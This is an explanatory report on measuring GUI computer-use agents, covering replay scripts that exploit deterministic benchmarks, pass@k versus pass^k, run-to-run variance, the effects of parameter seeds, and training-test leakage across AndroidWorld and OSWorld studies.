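The script has an advantage over the model because it needs only one success to copy. Suppose the model completes task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the researchers run it *k* times. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ

Now suppose that the benchmark is deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same initial state always have the same result. A stored success will then succeed again, so the script passes the task whenever at least one of the *k* runs did. Averaging over all *N* tasks gives

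expected success rate of the script = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ]

This average is also the definition of pass@k, a common measure of how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Here is how it works out for an imaginary benchmark with four tasks:

| Task | Model, one run | Script, from 5 runs | Script, from 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
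| C | 20% | 67.2% | 98.8% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 42.5% | 66.0% | 74.7% |

All of the script's gains come from tasks B and C, which the model completes some of the time. With one run per task, the script would do as well as the model on average, and more runs can't make it worse. The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging, because putting the overall 42.5% into it with *k* = 5 would give 93.7%, not 66.0%.

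The Meta researchers also prove that a script can get arbitrarily close to 100% on any static benchmark, given enough runs. The proof assumes that the model has some chance of completing every task, so it doesn't cover tasks like D. Recording a success could also take many runs. If the model completes a task 1% of the time, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of recording a success.

The researchers don't report *k* for their own experiment, but results from another OSWorld test can help estimate it roughly. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on each task. It succeeded in 70.2% of runs and completed 61.2% of the tasks all three times. The other 9 points must come from tasks that it completed once or twice, which make up 13.5% of the benchmark if it completed them all twice and 27% if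 it completed them all once. So it completed between 74.7% and 88.2% of the tasks at least once, and a perfect replay script made from those runs would have beaten the model's 70.2% success rate by at least four points. The half-point margin for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the Meta researchers recorded about one run per task, or that some of their replays failed.

Some replays probably fail, because OSWorld isn't perfectly deterministic. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested three smaller models with the randomness in their output turned off. In a deterministic environment, each model would then have passed a given task either every time or never. One of them, OpenCUA, succeeded in 25.9% of runs but completed only 18.0% of tasks all three times, so something in the environment must have differed between runs. Even a different time on the screen's clock might change a model's next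 action. A blind script would take the same actions whatever the clock showed, so it is less sensitive to small differences than the model it copies.

Replaying a recorded script is also more likely to work when tasks are short. Most OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten steps, according to a review of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. If each recorded action had a 99% chance of working again, a ten-step replay would succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a 28-step replay. Epoch AI also found that OSWorld's maintainers keep updating it, so anyone using recordings for long would have to replace some of them.

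### Why pass@k suits programs better

OpenAI researchers introduced pass@k in 2021 to test Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Running the model only *k* times would give a noisy estimate, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, so they generated a larger number of programs, *n*, and counted the correct ones, *c*. For each problem, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

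where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If three out of ten programs are correct, a random pair has a 1 − 21/45 ≈ 53% chance of including at least one correct program.

This is sensible to measure for code. A failed program leaves the problem as it was, so a developer can generate ten programs, test them all and keep one that works. But a GUI agent changes the application as it works. If the task is to send $50 to Alice, a failed run may already have sent $500, or sent the money to someone else. A user can't reset a bank account after each attempt the way researchers can reset a benchmark. The user also usually has no verifier to pick out the successful attempt, which is a problem even when the agent only has to answer a question.

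The proof about replay scripts doesn't by itself make pass@k a bad measure. Someone could also store every program that passed its tests, submit it again, and get a score equal to pass@k. That would be fine because the stored program is what the developer wanted and can usually handle new inputs, whereas a stored series of taps only works from one starting point.

For agents, pass@k shows whether success is possible at all. This matters when developers train an agent by trial and error, because the agent needs some successes to learn from. But pass@k is a poor guide to whether the agent will complete a task when someone asks it to.

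Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all *k* runs succeed. With three successes in ten runs, pass@2 is 53% but pass^2 is only 3/45, or about 7%. On OSWorld, Agent S3 running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

### Did the models memorise the tasks?

Pierluca D'Oro, who led the work on *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, called the replay result "weird but maybe trivial" in a 2026 talk, but argued that a benchmark shouldn't let a blind script beat a frontier model. The result shows that memory is enough to get a high score on fixed tasks, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 got its score that way. The script's recordings came from the model completing the tasks while looking at the screen.

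A model could learn something like the script if developers trained it on the benchmark's tasks or on published recordings of them. Epoch AI rates the risk of such contamination for OSWorld as medium. Scores have also risen a lot since the replay experiment. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2%. A fixed set of tasks can't show how much of this rise, if any, comes from familiarity with the tasks rather than skill.

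Some evidence suggests that models don't simply reproduce a memorised series of actions, which is the most extreme possibility. A model doing that should usually pass the same task every time, but on about 42% of the OSWorld tasks, Agent S3 passed in some of its ten runs and failed in others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also made cosmetic changes to the environment for two out of three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%. The success rate of a model that relied on remembered screen positions might have fallen much further, depending on how far the changes moved items on the screen.

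Neither result rules out a looser kind of memory, in which a model remembers which menu to open and which option to choose, then uses the screen to find them. Such a model would handle a new wallpaper but still do worse on an unfamiliar task.

### Would new values stop a script?

The Meta researchers didn't run their replay test on AndroidWorld, so we can only infer how a script would do there. If every test used the same seed, replay should work about as well as it does on OSWorld. With a new seed, a plain recording of the text-message task would send the old message to the old number and fail.

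A programmer could leave slots in the recording and have the script fill them with the new values from the instruction. For the text-message task, SendSms, the script would open the messaging app, tap the button for a new message, type {number}, move to the text box, type {message} and tap send. The rest of the instruction's wording never changes, so the script could easily find the two values. Rawles and colleagues empty the message database before each run, so the app should also look the same every time. As long as the layout stays fixed, this script would pass under any seed without using any information from the screen.

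A blind script has no information except the instruction. It can pass a template under every seed only if the instruction is enough to work out a series of actions that succeeds, whatever else the seed has put on the phone. Some AndroidWorld templates probably meet this condition and others don't:

| Template | Likely result for a blind script with slots | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a text message | Pass | Both values go into fixed places |
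| Set a timer without starting it | Pass | Each digit has a fixed key |
| Add an expense | Pass, with a recording for each category | Some categories need sideways scrolling, but the instruction names the category |
| Delete a named file | Usually fail | The file's place in the list depends on the other files |
| Say whether a note is a to-do item | Pass about half the time | The answer is "True" or "False", so the script can guess |
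| Say how many people attended a meeting | Usually fail | The number is only in the notes app |

A script can therefore sometimes pass even when a new value changes the path. In the expense task, the script could use the category in the instruction to choose the right recording. The file task is harder because the instruction doesn't include the file's position in the list. But if the app has a search box, the script could type the file's name and tap the only result.

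*Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (Bai, Zhang and Feng, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a system that reuses recorded actions to save time. If an order changes from one jasmine milk tea to two, the system can replace the number and keep most of the recording. If the user wants a different product, the system has to find it on the current screen. The system checks the screen before and after each recorded action, and hands control back to the agent if something doesn't match. On AndroidWorld, with five agents, more than 80% of the actions came from recordings. Of the tasks that an agent had already completed once, between 94.0% and 97.7% succeeded again. Only some of these tasks had new values, though, so the figures don't isolate the effect of changing them.

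*AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real test of scripts with slots. It had GPT-5 work through AndroidWorld tasks from three seeds and write a short program for each template, then tested the programs on a fourth seed. The programs alone completed 70.7% of the tasks, compared with 74.1% for an agent that used GPT-5 to choose every action, a difference of four tasks out of 116.

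These programs do check the screen. They find buttons by their labels in the accessibility tree, and they can ask a model to locate an item or read something. They relied on the model much less than the step-by-step agent did, using about 4% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Looking up the buttons seems important. One stage of the method turns a recorded action such as "click element 2" into an instruction to find a field by its description. When Chen and colleagues left out that stage, the success rate of the full system with GPT-4.1 fell from 51.7% to 40.2%.

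In *SkillDroid*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also replayed recordings with slots, on 15 types of phone task. All 79 replays succeeded, again with a program that finds each button on the current screen. The researchers argue that a plain recording would fail at the first unexpected pop-up or layout change. That is plausible for a phone in everyday use, but a benchmark that always resets to the same state removes most of those surprises.

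Drawing new values stops plain replay on many AndroidWorld templates, but a collection of 116 small programs, one per template, can still score nearly as well as the agent whose runs they came from. The collection would have no program to run for a 117th template.

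## How much does success change when only the parameters change?

Rawles and colleagues ran the first experiment on this question in 2024, using their own agent, M3A. At each step, M3A chose an action, compared the screen before and after it, and wrote a short note on what had happened. With GPT-4 Turbo, it completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks on three different seeds, an average of 29.0%. Other agents have since scored higher, but few later studies have repeated the full design.

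The gap between the best and worst seed is 6.9 points, or eight tasks, which could easily be chance. At a success rate of 29%, the simple standard error for 116 tasks is about 4.2 points, and three scores with that much error would typically span about 7 points. This probably overstates the noise, because tasks that the agent always passes or always fails don't add any. The seeds may therefore have had some effect, but three scores aren't enough to show it.

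### Twenty runs on each of five tasks

The second part of the study is better evidence. Rawles and colleagues picked five templates: editing a note, adding an expense, deleting the events on a given weekday, deleting a file, and counting the week's activities of one kind. M3A attempted each template 20 times with one fixed seed and 20 times with different seeds. The fixed seed gave it the same instance every time.

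M3A never added the expense or edited the note with the fixed seed, but it succeeded at each fairly often with different seeds. Of the five templates, only these two showed statistically significant differences. If the parameter values made no difference, five tests at the usual 5% threshold would give two or more significant results only about 2% of the time.

M3A did better here when the values changed, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Rawles and colleagues attributed the failures to "bad luck" with the seed, and a luckier seed might have made the same agent look perfect. The experiment therefore shows that instances of one template can differ greatly in difficulty, but not that new values lower success in general.

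In the runs with different seeds, M3A attempted each instance only once, so the number of passes can't show whether some instances were harder for it or whether the results varied by chance. If it had passed 8 out of 20, it might always pass those eight and always fail the other twelve, or it might have a 40% chance of passing each instance. Distinguishing these possibilities would take several runs on each of several instances. Rawles and colleagues instead looked at what the harder values required the agent to do.

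### When a value changes the procedure

In the ExpenseAddSingle template, M3A could add an expense if its category was immediately visible, such as "Housing" or "Social". It consistently failed with hidden categories, such as "Food" and "Other", because it didn't discover that the row of categories scrolled sideways.

M3A's success rate on this template therefore depends heavily on how often the generator picks a visible category. If the generator chose evenly among eight categories, three of them visible, M3A would score about 37.5%. But it would succeed every time on a visible category such as rent and fail every time on a hidden one such as lunch, even after retries.

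In the note template, MarkorEditNote, the seed determines whether the agent has to replace the existing text, add text at the top or add text at the bottom. Replacing text takes the most steps because the agent has to long-press the text, select it, delete it and then type. Rawles and colleagues describe adding text at the top as simpler, but M3A could get that wrong too. In a similar task, it tapped the text field and the app put the cursor after the existing text, so the new text ended up at the bottom. Adding text at the bottom is probably the easiest of the three edits, since those same actions would have been correct.

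### Three kinds of parameter

Parameters can affect a task in roughly three ways:

| What the value changes | Example | Effect on the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the text to enter | The number and message in a text message | None |
| The difficulty of the same work | How many recipes to delete, and how similar the others look | More repetition or closer reading |
| The skill required | A hidden expense category, or replacing a note instead of adding to it | An action that other values don't need |

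Another example of the first kind comes from Bai and colleagues, whose system for reusing recordings changes a timer's duration from 10 minutes to 15.

*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* describes a benchmark whose instructions for generating task variants forbid new steps, so a task can become harder only through more data and more confusing distractors. An easy variant has one or two groups of target items and two to five distractors that look clearly different. The hardest has five to eight groups and 12 to 20 distractors, some of which differ from a target in a single field.

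Hand-written parameter values can affect success just as much as random ones. On WebArena, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed every instance of only four out of 61 templates, and GPT-3.5 did so for none. Often, a model completed only one instance of a template. Some of this inconsistency could be luck, but some instances are plainly harder than others, such as copying all of Facebook's code repositories instead of one.

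The line between the second and third kinds depends on the agent. M3A did not know how to scroll sideways, but for an agent that does, "Food" takes only one more swipe than "Housing".

AndroidWorld gives every instance of a template the same step limit, so a parameter value that requires even one more swipe leaves the agent less room for mistakes. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested a phone agent without enforcing this limit. In 35 of its 193 successful runs, the agent took more actions than AndroidWorld normally allows.

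### Different results from the same seed

M3A's results also varied between runs of the same instance, even though Rawles and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word, and at 0 it should always choose the most likely one. The parameters therefore can't explain all the differences between runs with different seeds.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output, because a model's calculations can depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this source of variation as well, but their small models stayed inconsistent, and one of them, Qwen, became less reliable, completing 16.6% of tasks in all three runs, down from 22.2%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents' scores never varied less at temperature 0 and sometimes varied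 more.

The software on the screen adds more variation. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) lists clocks, notifications, loading times and leftover selections among the causes. A small early difference can lead the agent to a different action, which changes every later screen. Over three runs of the same desktop tasks, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, scored zero in at least one run and above zero in another.

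In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran their phone agent on AndroidWorld three times with seed 30. It scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%. This 6.9-point range is the same as M3A's range over three different seeds. Other agents vary much less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them.

### Newer agents on different seeds

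Many evaluations still use a single seed. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, for example, tests every method once per template with seed 30. This gives each method the same goals, but if the seed draws "Housing", the evaluation doesn't show whether the agent can select "Food".

Favreau and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison with stronger agents. Most of them work at Minitap, a company whose phone agent divides each task among five language-model components. They tested an early version of this agent and a simpler single-model agent with seeds 30 and 31, then an improved version of the Minitap agent with seeds 71 to 73. The table compares their results with the two earlier ones. The three scores for the improved version come from the list of its failed runs.

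| Agent | What changed between runs | Success rates | Range (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3A | Seed | 27.6%, 26.3%, 33.2% | 6.9 |
| Coati | Nothing | 89.7%, 87.1%, 82.8% | 6.9 |
| Minitap, early version | Seed | 78.4%, 87.9% | 9.5 |
| Single-model agent | Seed | 44.0%, 44.0% | 0 |
| Minitap, improved version | Seed | 98.3%, 96.6%, 99.1% | 2.6 |

The early version passed 14 tasks only with seed 31 and three only with seed 30. If each of these 17 tasks had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. That suggests a real difference between the two sets of runs, but it may not come from the parameters. Four of the 14 tasks involve the expense app, so a single problem in that app could have caused several failures. Another of the 14 is to turn the brightness up to maximum, which has no name or number to vary. The single-model agent also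 got the same total with both seeds, so seed 31 wasn't easier for every agent. One run per seed isn't enough to separate the effect of the parameter values from ordinary variation between runs.

The improved version failed only seven of its 348 runs, each on a different template. Five of these tasks required going through stored items: counting to-do notes, answering three questions about sports activities, and deleting recipes from a list that contained similar ones. The parameter values in such tasks can affect how much the agent has to read. This agent's remaining failures may therefore come from the second kind of parameter, although seven failures are too few to be sure. One of the failures on the sports questions may be due to the task itself, because the instruction and some of the app's entries could spell the activity differently.

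Favreau and colleagues count 92 templates that gave the improved version fresh instances, and all seven failures were on those templates. The agent passed all 72 runs on the other 24. (Gu and colleagues found 38 templates without fresh instances rather than 24, probably because the two groups counted differently.) New values might therefore lower success slightly, but if the seven failures were spread at random across all runs, none would fall in those 72 about one time in five.

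*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* makes a more controlled comparison, using pairs of DigiWorld tests with the same stored data, theme and starting screen but different values, such as sending $50 or $200. Claude Opus 4.6's success rates differed by an average of 18.6 percentage points within a pair. The average for each app ranged from 8.3 points in the auction app to 34.6 in the video app.

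The true effect of the parameters is probably smaller than measured. The researchers averaged the size of each difference regardless of direction, so random errors couldn't cancel out. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each test in a pair and attempted each 20 times, the two measured rates would still differ by an average of 12.5 points. Tests that the agent always passes or always fails would add no such error. Changing the stored data, theme or starting screen gave averages of 14 to 17 points on the same measure, so the parameters mattered at most slightly more than those other changes.

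### Memorised values or a missing skill?

M3A failed on hidden categories because it lacked the sub-skill of finding an option that is off the screen. Memorisation of the visible categories can't explain the failure, because Rawles and colleagues didn't train M3A on AndroidWorld's tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo came out before the benchmark did.

For an agent that has trained on the benchmark, either explanation is possible, but a test with carefully chosen values could tell them apart. Suppose an agent has practised adding expenses only in the "Housing" category. Researchers could then test it several times on each of three categories:

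| Housing (practised) | Social (new, visible) | Food (new, hidden) | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | It can find and select any category |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | It can select a new value but not find a hidden one |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | It has memorised the practised value |

Random seeds mix "Social" and "Food", so an average over seeds can't distinguish the last two rows. The actions in the failed runs can also help tell them apart. An agent that selects "Housing" when the instruction says "Food" is probably repeating what it did in training. One that searches the form and gives up probably hasn't learned that it needs to scroll.

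The middle row could still be partly a result of training. If the right category was always visible during training, the agent may have learned to choose from whatever is on the screen. Researchers could check this by giving it a task in another app that needs the same sideways scroll. If it scrolls there, it can scroll sideways but didn't do so in the expense form.

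## Does training on some tasks carry over to new ones?

Researchers faced this question with game-playing agents before GUI agents. Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. Researchers often tested these agents on the same levels they had practised, so a high score could come from skill or from memorising the levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) mentions Brute, a program that searches for a high-scoring series of moves and plays it without looking at the screen. At one point Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games, much as the replay script matched Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld.

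### Training on some seeds and testing on others

Zhang and colleagues built a maze game in which the agent collects objects that earn points and avoids objects that lose points. A seed determines each maze, so they could train agents on one pool of seeds and test them on another. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, in three versions of the game of increasing difficulty. The best agents reached the maximum score on their training mazes in every case, but their scores on new mazes varied widely. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on new ones in all three versions, and test scores rose with more training mazes.

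They also measured how much an agent could memorise. In the training mazes, they gave each object a chance of having its value reversed, so that something that normally added points would subtract them. When that chance is 50%, an agent can't tell an object's value from its appearance and can only do well by remembering individual mazes. With small training sets, agents still came close to the maximum score.

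Common safeguards didn't reliably prevent or expose this kind of memorisation. One safeguard, "sticky actions", sometimes repeats the agent's last move. This disrupts an agent that replays a fixed series of moves, but an agent that recognises the maze can correct its course. Similarly, changing only the starting screen in a GUI benchmark could stop a replay script but fail to detect an agent that had memorised the tasks.

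*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate their own levels. Agents were trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Testing the whole range of training set sizes takes a lot of computation, so the standard Procgen test uses 500 levels, roughly the point where training starts to improve performance on new levels.

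The number of training seeds an agent needs to generalise depends heavily on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018), five to ten seeds were enough for some simple control tasks, while a harder variant needed more. Phone agents might need fewer examples than Procgen agents because they start from a model that can already read a screen, and because a new AndroidWorld seed often changes only the text to type, whereas a new Procgen level changes the whole layout.

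In all these experiments, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. An agent that does well on new Procgen levels has handled new instances of a known template, but it has not been tested on a different game. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warns that an agent trained on generated levels can avoid overfitting to a fixed set of levels and still overfit to what the generator produces.

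### What counts as a new task?

Gu and colleagues use a mathematical model that makes this problem explicit. In a Markov decision process, an agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to another state and may receive a reward. A *contextual* Markov decision process adds a context *c*, which stays fixed from the start of a run to its end. The context can be the task instance, the template or the app. The full set of states is then

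*S* = *S*′ × *C*

where *S*′ contains the possible screens and action histories, and *C* contains the possible contexts. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts, *C*₁, and test it on another, *C*₂, with no overlap:

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ = ∅

The final reward *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the quantity of interest,

*J* = E[ *r* | *c* ∈ *C*₂ ],

is simply the success rate on contexts that the agent didn't train on.

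How strict this test is depends on whether a context means a task instance or a template. If it means an instance, the Bob Clark and Ivan Adams tasks are two contexts, so one can be used for training and the other for testing. If it means a template, they are the same context and must both be in the training set or both in the test set.

Gu and colleagues turned AndroidWorld into a benchmark called AndroidWorld-Generalization, which has a separate split for each meaning of "context". They used only the 78 templates that vary with the seed.

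| What is new in the test | Training instances | Test instances | Templates (training / test) | Apps (training / test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instances | 1,149 | 234 | 78 / the same 78 | 17 / the same 17 |
| Templates | 836 | 54 | 57 / 18 others | 14 / the same 14 |
| Apps | 905 | 48 | 62 / 16 others | 12 / 5 others |

The test instances come from seeds 7, 30 and 1234, and the training instances from 16 other seeds. Sixteen seeds and 78 templates should give 1,248 training instances, but different seeds sometimes draw the same values. Gu and colleagues removed 99 duplicates by hand, which left 1,149. Finding such duplicates requires comparing the instances themselves.

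For the template split, they left out apps with only one usable template and held back about a quarter of the remaining templates. The five test apps in the app split are an audio recorder, a clock, a map, a to-do list and a recipe app. Average difficulty, on AndroidWorld's scale from 1 to 3, is between 1.68 and 1.72 in every training and test set.

### What the 7B model learned

The agent in these experiments started as UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model with about 7 billion weights that had already learned from a large collection of GUI demonstrations. In each training step, it attempted two task instances eight times each, and the verifier marked every attempt. The training method, GRPO, then compared each attempt with the other seven at the same instance:

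advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, the agent learns nothing from the comparison.

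Gu and colleagues summarise their results as improvements of 26.1% on new instances, 15.7% on new templates and 8.3% on new apps. These are percentage points, and the 26.1 comes from a different experiment than the other two. In that experiment, the agent trained for 2,000 steps on a curriculum that began with easy tasks and added harder ones later:

| Test tasks | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
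| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 33.9% | 62.3% | 28.4 |
| Medium | 13.9% | 40.7% | 26.8 |
| Hard | 5.3% | 22.8% | 17.5 |
| All 116 templates | 23.0% | 49.1% | 26.1 |

With the curriculum, the agent reached 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across the three test seeds. Without it, the agent reached 45.1%, so the curriculum's advantage could be chance. The test also included the 38 templates that never vary, which were not in the training set, so about a third of the tasks tested the agent on new templates.

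For a fairer comparison, Gu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each split for 500 steps with the same settings. They repeated this with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

| What is new in the test | Gain with GRPO (points) | Gain with PPO (points) | Extra successes with GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instances | 21.8 | 17.1 | 51 of 234 |
| Templates | 15.7 | 15.7 | 8 or 9 of 54 |
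| Apps | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4 of 48 |

The last column is each gain multiplied by the number of test instances. Gu and colleagues also plot the success rates behind these gains as curves. On the template and app splits, success on the training tasks kept rising while success on the test tasks levelled off early, so the later practice apparently helped mostly with the templates the agent was practising.

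The agent had little opportunity to memorise single instances. Training took 500 steps with two instances each, or 1,000 draws from the 1,149 instances in the first training set. If the draws were even, the agent saw each instance less than once on average but practised each template about 13 times.

There were also few templates and apps to learn from. The agent tested on new templates had trained on 57 templates, and the agent tested on new apps had trained on 12 apps. Each template in the first test, and each app in the second, is the counterpart of one Procgen training level, and Procgen agents with 100 training levels usually did poorly on new levels. Gu and colleagues say that AndroidWorld's 20 apps and 116 templates limit how varied the training can be.

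### What carried over to new templates

Five of the 18 held-out templates went from failure to success. Gu and colleagues matched each with a training template that used a similar skill. Besides the map markers, these were:

- deleting named recipes, after practice at deleting recipes with a given ingredient;
- saying what is on the calendar at a given time, after practice at finding the first event after a given time;
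- saying whether a note is a to-do item, after practice at finding the number of attendees in a note;
- adding an expense, after practice at filling in a contact form.

The last pair is the most interesting, because the two forms are in different apps. But the pairing doesn't prove that practice with contacts caused the success with expenses. To check that, Gu and colleagues would have to train another agent without the contact template and see whether it still learned to add expenses.

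Part of the gain on question tasks might also come from the agent learning to submit answers at all. The original model answered none of the questions correctly, and Gu and colleagues had to add an "answer" action to its instructions. An agent that learns to use this action can improve on every question template, and on the to-do question it can improve even by guessing.

### How much 48 test instances can show

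On new apps, the trained agent had a net gain of four successes. It may have passed four instances that the original model failed, and lost none. In that case, if training made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. If the agent instead gained six and lost two, the evidence that training helped would be even weaker.

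The 48 instances are also less informative than 48 unrelated tasks would be, because they are three instances each of 16 templates, and eight of those templates are in the recipe app. An agent that learned to use that app's search button might pass several of them. Similarly, the 54 instances in the template split come from only 18 templates.

The 7.4-point difference between the gains on new templates and new apps could therefore easily be chance. Even the 13.5-point difference between new instances and new apps is only suggestive. The PPO results follow the same order, but they come from the same test tasks and starting model, so they can't show whether other templates would give the same result.

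### A little practice in the new apps

Gu and colleagues also tried few-shot adaptation, a short period of extra training on a few examples. They generated eight new instances for each of the five test apps and trained the agent on them for 50 more steps. When they trained a separate copy of the agent for each app, the success rate rose by 10.4 points, or five more successes out of 48. A single agent trained on all five apps scored 6.3 points lower than the separate copies, so it gained only about 4 points, or two more successes.

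The practice instances came from the same 16 templates as the test, with different seeds. After this training, the test therefore measured performance on new instances of practised templates, rather than on new templates or apps. The original gain and the per-app gain add up to about 18.7 points, close to the 21.8 points on the instance split. The training also relied on AndroidWorld's verifiers to mark each attempt, and an ordinary phone has no such program.

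### Fresh seeds for familiar templates

Leakage can also happen less visibly, when developers train on AndroidWorld's templates and then report an AndroidWorld score. A new seed usually keeps the agent from repeating an exact task, but the app, the goal and most of the steps are familiar. This is template-level leakage, because the agent has learned about the test through training even if no task instance appears in both.

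With enough practice, an agent will have seen even the values that change a procedure. If the three kinds of edit in the note-editing template are equally likely, an agent that practises 15 instances has less than a 1% chance of missing any of them. With a new seed, it will then get a different note, but almost never a kind of edit that it hasn't practised.

In *K2-Agent*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with a large model that plans, using written notes about each type of task, and a smaller model that carries out the steps. They recorded 103 human demonstrations, which cover nearly all of AndroidWorld's 116 templates. The planner turned each demonstration into notes, attempted the task and revised the notes after failures, stopping after three successes in a row or ten rounds. The smaller model trained on 606 single steps from demonstrations. The agent then completed 76.1%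 of AndroidWorld tasks, on the same templates with different seeds.

Testing on fresh seeds can expose errors in an agent's notes, as happened with an audio-recording task. The first version of the notes gave "presentation_fGwr.m4a", the file name in the demonstration, as the text to type, so the agent failed when the test required another name. The next version replaced the name with a slot but left out the step that cleared the app's default name, so the agent produced names that began with "Recording1". A third version restored that step and described the record button as a white circle. These notes should work for any file name, but they still cover only one template in one app.

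In a simpler version of the agent, with one model instead of two, notes containing such directions raised the success rate from 35.3% to 58.6%.

Wu and colleagues call their separation of training and test data strict because the two use different random parameters. However, some templates give the same instance for every seed, so a demonstration of one of these shows a task that is also in the test. Gu and colleagues found 38 such templates. Only 13 templates have no demonstration of their own, so if the count of 38 is right, at least 25 of the 103 demonstrations show a test task.

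In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on AndroidWorld's templates. They varied the values and initial states to produce a large pool of tasks, removed any that matched a test task in both, and kept 2,000. Their best agent, with 9 billion weights, scored 80.2%. V-Droid, which scored 59.5%, also learned from apps and tasks in AndroidWorld. These scores reasonably measure success on new instances, but they are weak evidence of how the agents would handle an unfamiliar template.

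Xu and colleagues provide some evidence about unfamiliar tasks. They used only AndroidWorld tasks in the reinforcement learning for their best agent, which raised its AndroidWorld score from 66.2% to 80.2%. Its score also rose on AndroidLab, a different benchmark with 138 tasks in nine apps, from 45.0% to 53.6%, a gain of about 12 tasks. Some of the improvement therefore carried over, though the gain was smaller than on AndroidWorld. On the recorded screens of AndroidControl, the agent's matching score for high-level instructions fell from 77.5% to 73.9%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it got worse at completing tasks.

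### Training in the same apps without the test templates

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMobile*, used AndroidWorld's emulator and its 20 apps but none of its test instructions. A program explored the apps at random and built a map of their screens and functions. A language model used this map to write about 2,800 new tasks. A strong model then demonstrated how to do them, often by taking over after a weaker one had made a mistake. Two smaller models trained on the results:

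| Model | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5% → 51.7% | 10.6% → 22.7% | 7.7% → 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6% → 64.7% | 43.5% → 51.5% | 9.4% → 17.7% |

Both models gained the most points on AndroidWorld, whose apps they had practised in. But the 7B model's success rate roughly doubled on all three benchmarks, so in relative terms its improvement carried over almost completely. The 8B model's relative gains were less consistent. Because absolute and relative gains can lead to different conclusions, it is hard to compare improvement across tests of different difficulty, and the same caution applies to the three splits in AndroidWorld-Generalization.

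Cheng and colleagues also checked how closely their tasks resembled AndroidWorld's, using a model to score how similar the instructions were in meaning. About 100 of their instructions (3.5%) scored above 0.7 against AndroidWorld's. This helps to rule out large-scale copying, but no similarity score marks the point where two instructions share a template. For example, the two map-marker templates need nearly the same actions. Cheng and colleagues therefore list the most similar pairs so that readers can judge.

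In a further test, Cheng and colleagues removed the training instructions most similar to the test tasks and trained again. Removing 10% made little difference, but removing 40% lowered performance clearly more than removing 40% at random. They explain that the larger cut removed basic functions of the apps, such as creating a calendar event. This is plausible, and success rates were higher on tasks that used more of the functions covered in training. However, the same pattern would appear if the agent depended on having trained on tasks very similar to the test tasks. To separate the two explanations, they could keep the basic functions in the training data and remove only the combinations that appear in the test.

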